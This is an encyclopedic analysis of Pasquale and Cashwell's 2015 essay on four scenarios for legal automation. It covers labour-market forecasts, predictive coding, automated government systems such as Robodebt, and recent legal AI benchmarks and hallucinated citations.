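# Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell's "Four Futures of Legal Automation" (2015)

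## The essay's question and its two variables

Legal automation is the use of software to do work that lawyers, judges or officials would otherwise do. Programs that search case law, fill in simple wills or sort the documents in a lawsuit are already routine. Scholars have discussed the subject since at least the 1960s, and by the early 2010s some writers expected software to replace many lawyers. *Four Futures of Legal Automation* (Pasquale and Cashwell 2015) questioned that expectation without predicting the opposite. Frank Pasquale was then a law professor at the University of Maryland, and Glyn Cashwell was a senior systems engineer at the firm Vistronix. Their essay of about twenty pages came out in June 2015 in *UCLA Law Review Discourse*, the online companion to the UCLA Law Review (63 UCLA L. Rev. Discourse 26).

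Pasquale and Cashwell start by asking whether software will replace lawyers or increase their earning power, and they expect some of both. They think which effect prevails depends on two variables: how much legal work software can do, and how much law a society chooses to have. Other writers had argued at length about the first but mostly ignored the second.

### The forecasts

Pasquale announced the essay in a blog post under the same title, *Four Futures of Legal Automation* (2015), where he called the mood he was writing against "automation apocalypse." The essay's footnotes cite a January 2015 article reporting a consulting firm's belief that AI could replace lawyers by 2030, and another, published days later, with a headline claiming that the latest technology would make lawyers obsolete. The law professor John McGinnis expected machine intelligence to cut many lawyers' incomes, and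 welcomed this.

A well-known estimate by an economist and a roboticist at Oxford contrasted with these forecasts. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) scored 702 American occupations by the probability that computers could take over the whole job. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as computerisable or not, trained a statistical model on nine features of those jobs, such as originality, negotiation and finger dexterity, and used it to score the full list. About 47 percent of US employment fell into the high-risk band, above 0.7. Lawyers scored 0.035, but paralegals fell into the high-risk band. Frey and Osborne reasoned that computerised legal research would help lawyers in the medium term, and that replacing lawyers would require machines with creative and social intelligence.

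The figure for lawyers is weaker evidence than it looks. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand and marked lawyers as not computerisable, so the score largely reflects their own judgement. The model could still depart from a label. It gave judges 0.40, although Frey and Osborne had marked them as not computerisable too. Administrative law judges, who had no label, got 0.64. On these scores, judges' work looked considerably easier to automate than lawyers' work.

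The reasoning behind the number has held up poorly, though the number itself has held up somewhat better. About ten years later, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, Frey still expected the creative and social bottlenecks to hold for the foreseeable future. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, conclude that advances in AI have since narrowed or removed many of them. Yet they also find that employment grew between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where AI is most applicable. Pasquale had already noted a similar pattern among paralegals in *Automating the Professions*, a review he wrote for the Los Angeles Review of Books after "Four Futures". He cites the economist James Bessen, who found that their numbers had "grown robustly" while software for searching electronic documents took over much of their work.

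Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do and acknowledged that they did not try to predict how legislatures or the public would respond. Where they mention law, they treat it only as a source of delay, as when driverless cars had to wait for states to change their statutes. In Pasquale and Cashwell's account, law can delay a machine that is ready to do a task, but it also determines what the task is.

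### Four scenarios from two variables

Pasquale and Cashwell call detailed prediction "a fool's errand." Citing two precedents, they instead use scenario analysis, which means describing several possible futures based on a few variables without assigning probabilities to them.

In *Technological Growth and Unemployment*, the sociologist Campa (2014) complains that futurists, especially engineers, treat technology as a cause and society as its consequence, "never the other way round." He builds his own four scenarios by crossing two outcomes, the end of work and the end of robots, with whether the ruling class planned them. He adds that forecasts can help bring about what they describe. Pasquale and Cashwell share that worry, and say they want to make it harder for policymakers to accept a highly automated future uncritically.

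The essay's title comes from the other precedent. Peter Frase, an editor at the American socialist magazine Jacobin, sketched four successors to capitalism in an article, Jacobin's *Four Futures* (2011), and later in a book. As he explains in an interview, the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, resources may be abundant or scarce, and society may be equal or hierarchical. The combinations are communism (abundance and equality), socialism (scarcity and equality), "rentism" (abundance and hierarchy) and "exterminism" (scarcity and hierarchy). Frase assumes that automation will keep increasing and asks who will benefit from it, whereas Pasquale and Cashwell treat automation itself as one of the uncertainties.

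Their grid looks like this:

| | Low regulation | High regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **High automation** | *Vestigial Legal Profession*: industries deregulate, software takes over routine legal work, and lawyers lose numbers and influence. | *Society of Control*: machines monitor people and apply rules to them, for governments and for companies. |
| **Low automation** | *Status Quo*: deregulation continues, but software advances slowly and lawyers keep most of their work. | *Second Great Compression*: new rights and new duties for business narrow the gap in incomes and create work for lawyers. |

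The last of these names refers to what economists call the Great Compression, the period from about 1947 to 1979 when American incomes grew at similar rates across the population.

Any such grid omits a lot. In *The End Is Always Near*, published in The New Inquiry, a reviewer of Frase's book objected that he leaves out countless futures "that pivot on other axes." In law, who owns the software and how much public money is available for people who cannot afford a lawyer might each matter as much as how capable the software is.

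### What "regulation" means here

Pasquale and Cashwell use "regulation" to mean much more than the licensing of lawyers, its usual meaning in discussions of the legal profession. They write that a society can be "more or less regulatory and more or less open to procedural ..." Regulation is high where the law constrains business and gives people enforceable rights and procedures, and low where it does little of either.

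Pasquale and Cashwell give national examples. American lawyers gained importance under the New Deal and the Great Society, when they worked out the reach and limits of new social and economic rights. Pasquale and Cashwell thought that the health insurance reforms of the Affordable Care Act and the financial reforms of the Dodd-Frank Act might have a similar effect. They saw opposing pressure from shrinking government staffs, judges hostile to regulators, and wealthy companies and individuals able to turn opinion against the kind of legal work that people once thought essential.

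At least one news report misread the regulation variable. Global Legal Post's *Regulation could dampen effect of AI on law, says paper* reported that Pasquale and Cashwell had argued that "the level of regulation of legal services" matters as much as technology. That thesis would be about whether the bar can keep software companies out of its market. High regulation would then more or less guarantee low automation, and the Society of Control, where both are high, would hardly make sense.

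Under Pasquale and Cashwell's definitions, a legislature could keep every licensing rule and still eliminate a field of practice by abolishing the claims its lawyers bring. It could also let anyone sell legal advice and still increase the amount of legal work by giving tenants or patients new rights.

The variable in the grid determines how much legal work exists and of what kind, not who is licensed to do it. The two are easy to confuse because licensing also comes up in the essay. Providers of online legal forms have faced lawsuits, and Pasquale and Cashwell discuss how far these companies can go in advising customers. In the *Four Futures of Legal Automation* blog post, Pasquale also writes that lawyers should worry less about machines than about the decision-makers who can give a machine's output the legal effect that a qualified person's work once had.

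### How a change in the law changes what software can do

The essay's central argument connects the two variables. A change in the law can make a dispute possible or impossible to automate, even if the software doesn't change.

The argument depends on the difference between easy and hard cases. In an easy case, settled law plainly decides the matter, as when a contract specifies the damages for the breach that occurred, or one car rear-ends another and damages only the bodywork. A program can handle these cases because it needs few facts and each fact has a known consequence. In a hard case, the facts are unusual, the wording is ambiguous or one right conflicts with another, and somebody has to use judgement. Pasquale and Cashwell point out that courts and legislatures can make an easy case hard or a hard case easy, and they give an example of each.

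When a customer believes that a company has cheated her, a court might have to decide what the company promised, whether its terms were fair, how much she lost and whether thousands of other customers may join her in a class action. But the company can add a clause to its terms of service, which almost nobody reads, by which customers give up the right to join a class action or even to go to court. If judges enforce the clause, the only question left is whether she clicked "agree", and the company's records show whether she did. Pasquale and Cashwell write that a robot "could dispose of nearly all cases" of this sort.

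The clause makes only the lawsuit easy. The underlying complaint is just as complicated as before, and a private arbitrator could still hear it, though few people will pursue a small sum alone. The example also depends on judges treating the click as conclusive. The case would become hard again if a court were willing to ask whether the terms were unconscionable, or whether anyone can meaningfully consent to a text she has not read.

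The opposite reversal concerns search engines. Suppose the top Google result for a man's name is a bankruptcy action against him from twenty years ago. In the United States he cannot sue Google over it, so a program could handle every such complaint by rejecting it. In Europe he can challenge the result under what the press calls the "right to be forgotten" and Pasquale and Cashwell more accurately call the right to be delisted. Someone must then decide whether the bankruptcy is still relevant, how much the result harms him, and whether the public's right to know outweighs his privacy and reputation. A lender and a voter might reasonably want different answers. These judgements create new work for lawyers and policy advisers.

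The two examples show that whether a dispute is "easy" has little to do with whether its outcome is fair. The car accident is easy because the law has a clear answer on the merits, while the American search complaint is easy because the law gives the complainant nothing. Anyone who measured the share of disputes that software can resolve would count both, and could mistake a loss of rights for progress in computing.

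But more rights do not always mean harder cases. A statute that entitled every passenger on a late flight to a fixed sum would create a new right, and a program could use the airline's own data to make the payments. The right to be delisted is hard to automate because it sets an open-ended standard. Pasquale and Cashwell note that simple and precise rules are easy to automate, but their grid covers only how much law there is, not what form it takes.

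### Whether the two axes are independent

A more serious problem is that a two-by-two grid works best when either variable can change without the other, and by Pasquale and Cashwell's own argument these two cannot. Automation rises when the law strips people of rights, because hard cases become easy, and falls when the law creates open-ended rights. Automation in turn affects regulation, they say, because lawyers lose prestige as machines take over their tasks, and with it the ability to propose more complex regulation.

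All of these influences favor two of the grid's four cells, the Vestigial Legal Profession and the Second Great Compression. If these were the only influences, the other two cells would be empty.

The two variables do not fully determine the four futures. The Status Quo also depends on weak software, which cannot take over the work even where deregulation allows it. The Society of Control depends on a particular kind of law, with many rules and few ways to contest them. Those rules mostly burden citizens and small firms, and Pasquale and Cashwell concede that due process is hard to write into code. In the Second Great Compression, the rules burden large businesses, and ordinary people can enforce them. The grid puts both of these futures under "high regulation," which suggests that this variable combines two, the amount of rule-making and the strength of procedural protection. Separating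 them would produce eight futures and make the essay much less convenient to use.

Part of the problem goes away if the automation axis stands for technical capability alone, which is roughly what Frey and Osborne tried to measure. Capability does not depend much on legal rules such as whether Europeans may challenge their search results. The amount of legal work that software does would then depend on both variables. Pasquale and Cashwell introduce the axis as the susceptibility of legal work to automation, but their scenarios describe how much of that work has been automated.

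The distinction matters more now than in 2015. If the bottlenecks have narrowed as far as Broady and colleagues say, technical failure alone is less and less likely to keep a society in the bottom row. It would have to choose to stay there, through rights that require judgement or rules that reserve certain decisions for people.

Pasquale acknowledged in an interview, Global Legal Post reported, that the future may be a mixture of the four cells. Frase and Campa, whom he took as models, had come to much the same view. Frase, according to the reviewer Szetela, expects a combination of all four of his own futures, and Campa expects an outcome between his best and worst cases that varies by country.

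If all four scenarios can hold at once, as the essay concedes, almost no outcome would count against the grid. The concession also suggests that the grid is better applied to one field of law at a time. Pasquale and Cashwell lean this way when they tie the Vestigial Legal Profession to the practice areas that serve deregulating industries, and when they call for research on law's separate fields. Within a single field, their central claim can be tested. If it is right, software should resolve a larger share of disputes after a court or legislature removes a right, even without any new invention, and a smaller share after one creates an open-ended right.

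## The two futures with extensive automation

Software does much of the legal work in two of the four futures: the Vestigial Legal Profession, where regulation is low, and the Society of Control, where it is high. Pasquale and Cashwell took the first largely from a writer who looked forward to it.

### McGinnis's forecast

John McGinnis argued in *Machines v. Lawyers* (City Journal, 2014) that law is an information technology, "a code that regulates social life," and that computing will disrupt it at least as much as it disrupted journalism. He expects machines to take over, to some degree, five kinds of work that he says make up the bulk of legal practice: sorting documents for a lawsuit, finding precedents, filling in legal forms, drafting simple briefs and memos, and predicting case outcomes.

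A few very talented lawyers would prosper, because software would extend their reach and they would need fewer associates. "Journeyman lawyers," who write routine wills and standard contracts or review documents on short-term contracts, would face a bleak future. McGinnis thought the public would gain, since people of modest means could afford legal help. McGinnis and Pearce (2014), in *The Great Disruption*, made the same case for an academic audience and expected machine intelligence to erode lawyers' monopoly faster.

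McGinnis also expects automation to change politics. He argues that lawyers have earned money from complicated and changing rules ever since the regulatory state grew up in the twentieth century, and so they have pressed for more of them. Computing entrepreneurs do better with stable rules and limited government. As they replace lawyers as a political influence, he expects politics to become friendlier to markets and more guided by data. He concedes that successful innovators may later use government to hold back newcomers, but he expects technology to move too fast for that to work well.

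McGinnis also considers whether regulation might protect lawyers from automation. He thinks specialists in a fast-changing field, such as the Dodd-Frank financial rules, could flourish for a while because machines learn from patterns and a new field offers few past cases. Pasquale and Cashwell would agree with this, but not with his further claim that any growth in regulation will be "no match for the growth in computational power." They think legislatures and courts can keep creating questions that need human judgement, while McGinnis thinks machines will eventually be able to answer those questions too.

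Pasquale replied the same year in *A More Nuanced View of Legal Automation* (2014), published on Balkinization. He objected that businesses lobby for many of the complicated rules that McGinnis blames on lawyers. But he conceded that where courts let companies impose whatever terms they like, the law becomes simple enough for a computer to parse. "Domination makes automation much easier," he wrote. A year later, he and Cashwell built their argument about easy and hard cases on the same idea.

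*Four Futures of Legal Automation* raises further doubts about McGinnis's two political camps. Many of the most powerful and best-paid American lawyers work for deregulation. They win rulings that stop whole bodies of law from applying to business, and they helped to narrow antitrust law. On the other side, Google's employees have donated mostly to Democrats. Pasquale and Cashwell find a weaker form of the forecast plausible. People at the top of technology firms may favor deregulation because lower legal costs make them richer, and most lawyers below the elite firms have some interest in keeping the rules that give them work.

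### From simple rules to fewer lawyers

The Vestigial Legal Profession comes about through a cycle. Software takes over the work that simple, precise rules generate, and the profession needs fewer people. Lawyers lose prestige, so their proposals for more complex regulation have less influence. Fewer of those proposals pass, the law stays simple or becomes simpler, and software can take over more legal work.

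Pasquale and Cashwell expect the gains and losses from automation to follow inequality in the wider society. Machines would replace people at the bottom of the profession and increase the power of those at the top. Small firms might struggle to compete because their lawyers do much of the routine work themselves. McGinnis predicted a similar split, but thought that cheaper services would narrow the gap between rich and poor consumers. Pasquale and Cashwell focus instead on who could still enforce their rights. The wealthiest firms and people would become nearly untouchable because rules would bar claims against them or send those claims to fast, low-stakes arbitration. Poorer people would become more vulnerable, and lawyers would have little to gain from suing them.

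The step from fewer lawyers to simpler rules is the weakest in this cycle. The lawyers who lose work write wills and sort documents, and few of them have much influence over banking legislation. The lawyers who influence it are mostly those whom software makes more productive, so the profession could lose many members without losing the ones who lobby.

The cycle could still operate, for the same reason Pasquale and Cashwell give against McGinnis. If many elite lawyers are paid to get rid of rules, automation could advance deregulation by strengthening those lawyers, even if the profession as a whole kept its prestige.

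### Predictive coding and *Lola v. Skadden*

The essay's main example of software that already replaces legal labor is predictive coding. During discovery, each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents, and a large company may have to search an enormous number of emails and files. A lawyer reads a sample and rates how useful each document is. The software learns which features go with which ratings and looks for similar documents in the rest of the collection. People then have far fewer documents to read. Pasquale and Cashwell write that this can cut the time spent in discovery by 75 percent, and cite a 2012 RAND Corporation report among other sources.

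The importance of such a saving depends on how much time lawyers spent on the task, and Pasquale and Cashwell admitted that they lacked this data. For *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) obtained some from invoices that law firms had sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015. In firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, document review made up 4.1 percent of billed hours, so cutting it by three quarters would have removed about 3 percent of all billed hours. Legal analysis and strategy took 28.5 percent, and court appearances and preparation another 13.9 percent.

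From these figures and a review of the technology, Remus and Levy concluded that automation measurably affected demand for lawyers' time, but less than popular accounts suggested. They looked about ten years ahead and did not expect software that could write sports stories and short legal memos to write briefs soon. Language models have since made that kind of drafting much easier to automate, so their estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Legal writing accounted for 11.4 percent of hours in the same invoices, nearly three times as much as document review.

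Document review also looks small in their data because large firms had already passed much of it to contract lawyers, whose hours do not appear on the invoices. One of these lawyers was David Lola, whose case Simon, Lindsay and colleagues (2018) describe in *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession*. Lola held a California license and worked in North Carolina for the law firm Skadden, Arps through a staffing agency. He spent fifteen months on one review, working 45 to 55 hours a week at $25 an hour. Software had already marked most of the documents. By his account, he checked them for search terms, sorted them into categories that others had chosen and sometimes blacked out passages. He sued for overtime pay, which federal rules deny to licensed lawyers who are practicing law.

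A district court dismissed the suit. In July 2015, a month after the essay came out, the federal appeals court in New York revived it. The court held that practicing law under North Carolina law takes at least a little independent judgement, and that Lola had adequately alleged that he used none. People often cite the decision for a broader rule, that work a machine could do entirely is not the practice of law. The opinion contains nearly those words, but only in describing what both sides had agreed at oral argument, after Judge Raymond Lohier pressed them on whether a computer could do Lola's job.

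The case went back to the lower court and settled for $75,000, which Lola shared with two other plaintiffs. It produced no binding rule on whether document review is legal work. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this but still call the decision a watershed, because by its reasoning every advance in software could move another task outside the profession.

If courts adopted that logic, lawyers could lose work without any deregulation in Pasquale and Cashwell's sense. A task that is not the practice of law needs no law license, so companies could sell it without employing lawyers. Lola's own aim was to claim a right as a worker, but to get it he had to argue that his work was mechanical. If he had won, human document review would have become more expensive, and software would have looked even cheaper by comparison.

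### Legal employment and an AI arbitrator

So far, American legal employment has not shrunk as the scenario would suggest. In *Rise of the Robot Lawyers?* (2019), Markovic reported twenty years of steady growth in lawyers' numbers and wages. The growth has continued since language models arrived. Mehta (2026), in *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026*, reports about 1.237 million jobs in legal services in April 2026, about 20,800 more than a year earlier. But ABA Journal's *Job growth in legal industry slows for first time since 2024* describes a small fall in March that ended a year and a half of gains.

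The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects faster job growth for lawyers than for their assistants. Its *Lawyers* lists 864,800 jobs in 2024 and projects 4 percent growth by 2034. Its *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists 376,200 jobs in 2024 and projects almost no change, partly because AI may reduce demand. This difference is consistent with software replacing routine work first. In August 2026 the Bureau still expected legal occupations as a whole to grow about as fast as the average up to 2035.

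These projections cannot settle the argument with McGinnis because they assume much of what he disputes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, and warns that its methods would probably not give reasonable results if progress became much faster. The bureau does adjust its projections for AI where it finds convincing evidence. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists legal services among the fields where the bureau has concentrated these adjustments, and calls the uncertainty "very high."

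Employment of new graduates may give an earlier signal, since they traditionally do the work that software takes over first. Gray and Taylor (2026), in *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025*, report results for NALP, an association of legal career professionals. Of the graduates whose status it knew, 92.8 percent had jobs, and a record 84.6 percent had jobs that require admission to the bar. Even so, graduates found 7.7 percent fewer jobs than the year before, though the class was also 7 percent smaller. Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 7.5 percent fewer graduates, their first decrease since the class of 2014.

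Gray asks whether this is a correction after several exceptional years or the start of a structural shift that generative AI helps to cause. McGinnis predicted that the best lawyers would need fewer associates, so a lasting decline at the largest firms would support his prediction. But one year is limited evidence, and these firms still hired about two thirds more graduates than they did from the class of 2014.

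The sharpest fall, which was unrelated to software, was in federal hiring of new graduates. It dropped by 37 percent after the Trump administration froze recruitment in January 2025. Public interest hiring fell by 14 percent as the government cut funding and contracts. This supports Pasquale and Cashwell's claim that political choices can matter as much to lawyers as technology does. It also shows how easily someone could blame AI for job losses that a government caused.

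Arbitration is a more direct example of software resolving disputes. In September 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division announced an AI arbitrator, scheduled for use from November (AAA-ICDR, 2025). It evaluates the merits of each claim and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can revise and must authorize before it takes effect. Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* calls it "a supervised workflow for a very specific subset of cases." Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. It handles only two-party construction disputes decided on documents without a hearing, and both parties must agree to use it.

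The tool fits Pasquale and Cashwell's account of where automation starts, in a narrow class of disputes with a written record and many similar past decisions. It fits their account of power less well, since the parties can still choose a human arbitrator. That would change if companies put an AI arbitrator into consumer terms of service, where "choosing" it might mean only clicking "agree."

### The Society of Control

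Even if automation helps large corporations to escape regulation, as McGinnis expects, Pasquale and Cashwell argue that it can bring more regulation for citizens and small firms. They name this future after the "societies of control" that the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze described in a short essay, which appeared in English in 1992. Deleuze contrasted these societies with an older order in which schools, factories and prisons disciplined people inside their walls. In societies of control, people are controlled continuously and outside such walls. One of his examples is a city where people need an electronic card to pass each barrier, and a computer that tracks them can refuse the card on any given day.

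The essay uses an example from the legal theorist Lawrence Solum, who imagined an "Artificially Intelligent Traffic Authority." It would vary the traffic rules at random, run controlled experiments on the results and adapt to how people drive. Electronic surveillance would detect violations, and cranes at key intersections would lift offenders out of the traffic. Solum used the example to question the usual distinction between human and artificial meaning in law, not to recommend such a system.

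Pasquale and Cashwell ask what the cranes would do with protesters who block a highway, or with a driver whose license has expired. A police officer can decide to leave the protesters alone for an hour, but the cranes would make only the exceptions that somebody had built into the system. They point out that subprime lenders can already stop a borrower's car remotely as soon as a payment is late.

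The other examples are more ordinary. A government that can pay a tax refund straight into a bank account could use the same connection to deduct a fine after a camera catches the account holder's car running a red light. The US tax authority receives too many returns for its staff to read, so it programs "audit flags" to select returns to examine or reject. Security officials use algorithms to help decide who may board a flight, and some courts use data to adjust sentence lengths. Copyright owners also use automated enforcement. A program once cut off the online broadcast of an awards show when it detected protected material.

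The machine's role varies across these cases. A judge can consider a score or ignore it, and a human examiner can review a tax return flagged for audit. The copyright program acted before anyone could object that the use was lawful. Pasquale and Cashwell put all of these under one heading, but a society would need many systems like the copyright program to closely resemble Solum's intersection.

### Why automated control might fail

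Pasquale and Cashwell doubt that the automated systems in a Society of Control would stay under control. Their evidence comes from finance, which has spent more than most industries on automating trading and compliance. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost hundreds of points within minutes. Traders had programmed strategies that reacted to one another in fractions of a second, in ways that nobody had planned. As buyers and sellers disappeared, some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. Prices recovered the same day. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million through a software fault that took nearly an hour to fix.

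Pasquale and Cashwell infer that if some programs generated rules and others helped people evade them, people would have little idea what rules or patterns of conduct would emerge. The flash crash supports this, because each program may have done what its owner intended, and the trouble came from the combination. Knight Capital illustrates a simpler danger, in which one firm's faulty software did great damage before anyone could stop it.

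Most automated government looks more like the second case. A single mistaken rule can affect hundreds of thousands of people before an official notices, even though a wrong decision on one benefit claim does not usually cause a wrong decision on another.

Due process is supposed to catch such mistakes. It generally requires an agency to tell people what it has decided and why, and to let them respond to someone who can change the result. A program can send the notice and accept a reply, but it can't weigh a new fact or an objection to the rule itself unless someone anticipated it. Pasquale and Cashwell cite automated welfare programs and the Affordable Care Act's health insurance exchanges, where software wrongly denied benefits and caused long delays.

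Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a later and much larger example. It looked for people who had received too much in benefits. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the program took the person's yearly income from tax office records and spread it evenly over the year. It then treated any apparent overpayment as a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Someone who had worked for six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have cheated.

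In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Robodebt adds to Pasquale and Cashwell's argument about easy and hard cases, because officials turned a hard case into an easy one without any change in the law. They replaced a difficult question about fortnightly earnings with an easy one about a yearly average. The program needed only division, so this kind of automation did not require advanced AI.

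Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar experience. From 2013 to 2015 it used software to accuse claimants of fraud, and it seized wages and tax refunds to collect the penalties. When the state reviewed about 22,000 findings made without human involvement, it concluded that about 93 percent involved no fraud. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

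While they ran, both systems had the features of a Society of Control: many decisions, heavy burdens on people with little money, and few practical ways to object. Courts gave a remedy in each case, but only years after the first demands went out, and only because lawyers took up claims that were individually small. Pasquale and Cashwell had predicted that the most successful lawyers in this future would both use automation and identify where others had misapplied it. The lawyers in Australia and Michigan were able to challenge misapplied automation because their clients still had the right to sue.

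## The two futures with limited automation, and the authors' preference

In the other two futures, software takes over little more legal work than it did in 2015. If regulation is also low, the result is the Status Quo, in which lawyers may lose importance without losing many jobs. *Four Futures of Legal Automation* devotes more space to this scenario than to any other, and most of that space covers the limits of software.

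### Why automation might stall

Pasquale and Cashwell begin with the cost of eDiscovery. Predictive coding can reduce the amount of reading, but vendors charge by the gigabyte and businesses keep producing more data. Federal rules let each side demand anything relevant that is not privileged, so the search grows with the archive. Lawyers still have to negotiate its scope and black out trade secrets. A company that overlooks a storage device risks sanctions, as happened in an antitrust case over airline baggage fees. Any savings may not reach clients, because leading firms can charge a premium for using the software.

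Pasquale and Cashwell accept that software can handle easy cases, but people often settle those without a lawyer, so automating them would cost lawyers little income. Lawyers earn more from hard cases, where an exception might apply or the nearest precedent is only similar. Software that learns from patterns tends to treat a hard case like the easy case it resembles. Laypeople who use the software may also leave out the fact that matters, or say that there was a formal offer and acceptance when there was not.

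In one of the essay's examples, a client follows a program's advice to settle, unaware that a court would have refused to enforce the contract. Suppose the owner of a small cleaning business leases a machine for three years at $500 a month. She returns it after a year, but a clause in the lease requires her to pay the remaining $12,000. She answers the program's questions about whether she signed, when she stopped paying and what the clause says. Her answers match an easy case, so the program advises her to accept an offer to settle for $9,000.

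A lawyer would also ask how she came to sign. If the salesman rushed her and the clause was in small print, she might argue that it is unconscionable, meaning so one-sided and so unfairly obtained that a court should not enforce it. The program did not include that question, and she had no reason to bring it up. Nobody is likely to discover the mistake, because the settlement ends the dispute before a judge sees the lease.

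Pasquale and Cashwell also doubted that machines could match human creativity. A good lawyer may argue that a rule should not apply to certain facts because the result would be unfair, inefficient or hard to administer. They thought a computer was unlikely to notice that such an argument was available, a view they based partly on Frey and Osborne's account of creative and social intelligence. They saw no clear replacement coming soon for much of the work of advising clients, investigating facts and applying the law to those facts.

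### How the technical claims have aged

Several of these claims are now out of date. Pasquale and Cashwell wrote that nobody could prepare follow-up questions for every possible set of facts, and that the language of statutes and court opinions is hard to translate into algorithms. Language models don't require either step, because they work from the text itself and can write a new question in reply to whatever a user tells them. A current model could, for example, ask the owner of the cleaning business how she came to sign.

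Software also does well on short, well-defined legal tasks. The best models answer more than 88 percent of questions correctly on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a leaderboard for brief exercises in legal reasoning. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with human lawyers. The software was more accurate, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), but the study covered only general research questions, not tasks such as drafting pleadings.

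Longer research is harder for software. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on 413 questions about American law. Practicing attorneys wrote the questions around new sets of facts and listed the points a correct answer must include, about nine per question. The models could search the web and case law. An answer counted as correct only if it made every required point and its citations checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9 percent of the questions correctly and earned 85.4 percent of the available partial credit. By early November, the top score on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard (2026) had reached 55.8 percent. A client could not safely rely on software alone, though these scores do not show that it is worse than a lawyer, since lawyers make mistakes too.

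Drozdov and colleagues found that all thirteen models did worse on questions that required reconciling several authorities, often conflicting ones. Across the models, the success rate was 20.4 percent on these questions and 29.9 percent on the rest. The questions that required reconciling authorities come close to what Pasquale and Cashwell's essay calls hard cases.

Pasquale and Cashwell's worry that software would miss changes in the law has held up less well. Questions about whether a rule was still valid were about as hard as the average question. But this result depends on the models being able to look things up. Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9 to 8.7 percent. *PLawBench* (2026), another evaluation of legal work, reports that GPT models tended to cite repealed or outdated statutes, probably because their training data was old.

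The main evidence on drafting comes from a benchmark by the legal software company Harvey. A model receives an instruction and a client's files and has to produce a finished piece of work for review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). In Harvey's first results, from May 2026, the best model fully completed 7.1 percent of the private tasks. In November, the best score in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) was 27.1 percent. Corrections to the test account for some of the difference, but progress was clearly fast.

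That leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3 percent of the criteria but still failed most tasks, because missing one criterion is enough to fail. If a task had 35 criteria and the model met each independently with probability 0.963, it would complete the task with probability 0.963³⁵, or about 27 percent. A lawyer who knows the field could often fill such a gap quickly, but a client working alone would not know that anything was missing.

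Advising a client directly may be harder still. *LexRubric* (2026) reports that most strong models tested on Chinese law scored higher on judicial examination questions than on legal consultation. This fits the essay's concern about laypeople but does not show that missing facts caused the difference.

Pasquale and Cashwell did not discuss the possibility that software would invent the law it cited. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2026) is a database of court decisions about such inventions. One early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer relied on ten cases that ChatGPT had made up. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. Vaquill (2026) reports that it held 2,184 by October 10, 2026,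 including 1,492 from the United States.

These counts don't give an error rate, because more lawyers now use AI and more judges look for its mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. Some newer systems do much better when they work from a fixed set of files. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which checks each document against its sources, the top-ranked system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, made about three serious fabrications per hundred tasks. Muse Spark 1.3 made 168 per hundred, even though it met more of the grading criteria than any other model in the top fifteen, so a thorough, well-organized document can still contain false statements.

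Courts hold lawyers responsible for these errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three attorneys violated professional rules and sanctioned two of them. A lawyer who has to check every citation saves less time. Pasquale and Cashwell made a similar point about companies using online forms for important deals: "Risk aversion may trump technology diffusion."

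The claim about creativity is harder to test in law. Drozdov and colleagues left out strategy, negotiation and client counseling because these have no single correct answer to grade. The claim has lost most of its support as a general claim about computers, given what Broady and colleagues found about Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks.

### Why better software might not make law cheaper

The argument about eDiscovery has held up better than the others because it does not depend on software being weak. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make a similar argument about legal services in general in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. They distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a favorable settlement. AI can make outputs much cheaper. But the outcome of a lawsuit often depends on doing better than the other side,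 so if both sides can file twice as many motions for the same money, both may do so without either gaining an advantage.

Curl and his coauthors point to the move from paper to digital documents. Better search tools could have made discovery cheaper. Instead, lawyers could demand far more material from their opponents, or overwhelm them with it, to push them toward a settlement. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the figures end before predictive coding became common and, as Curl and his coauthors acknowledge, research on the costs of discovery is limited.

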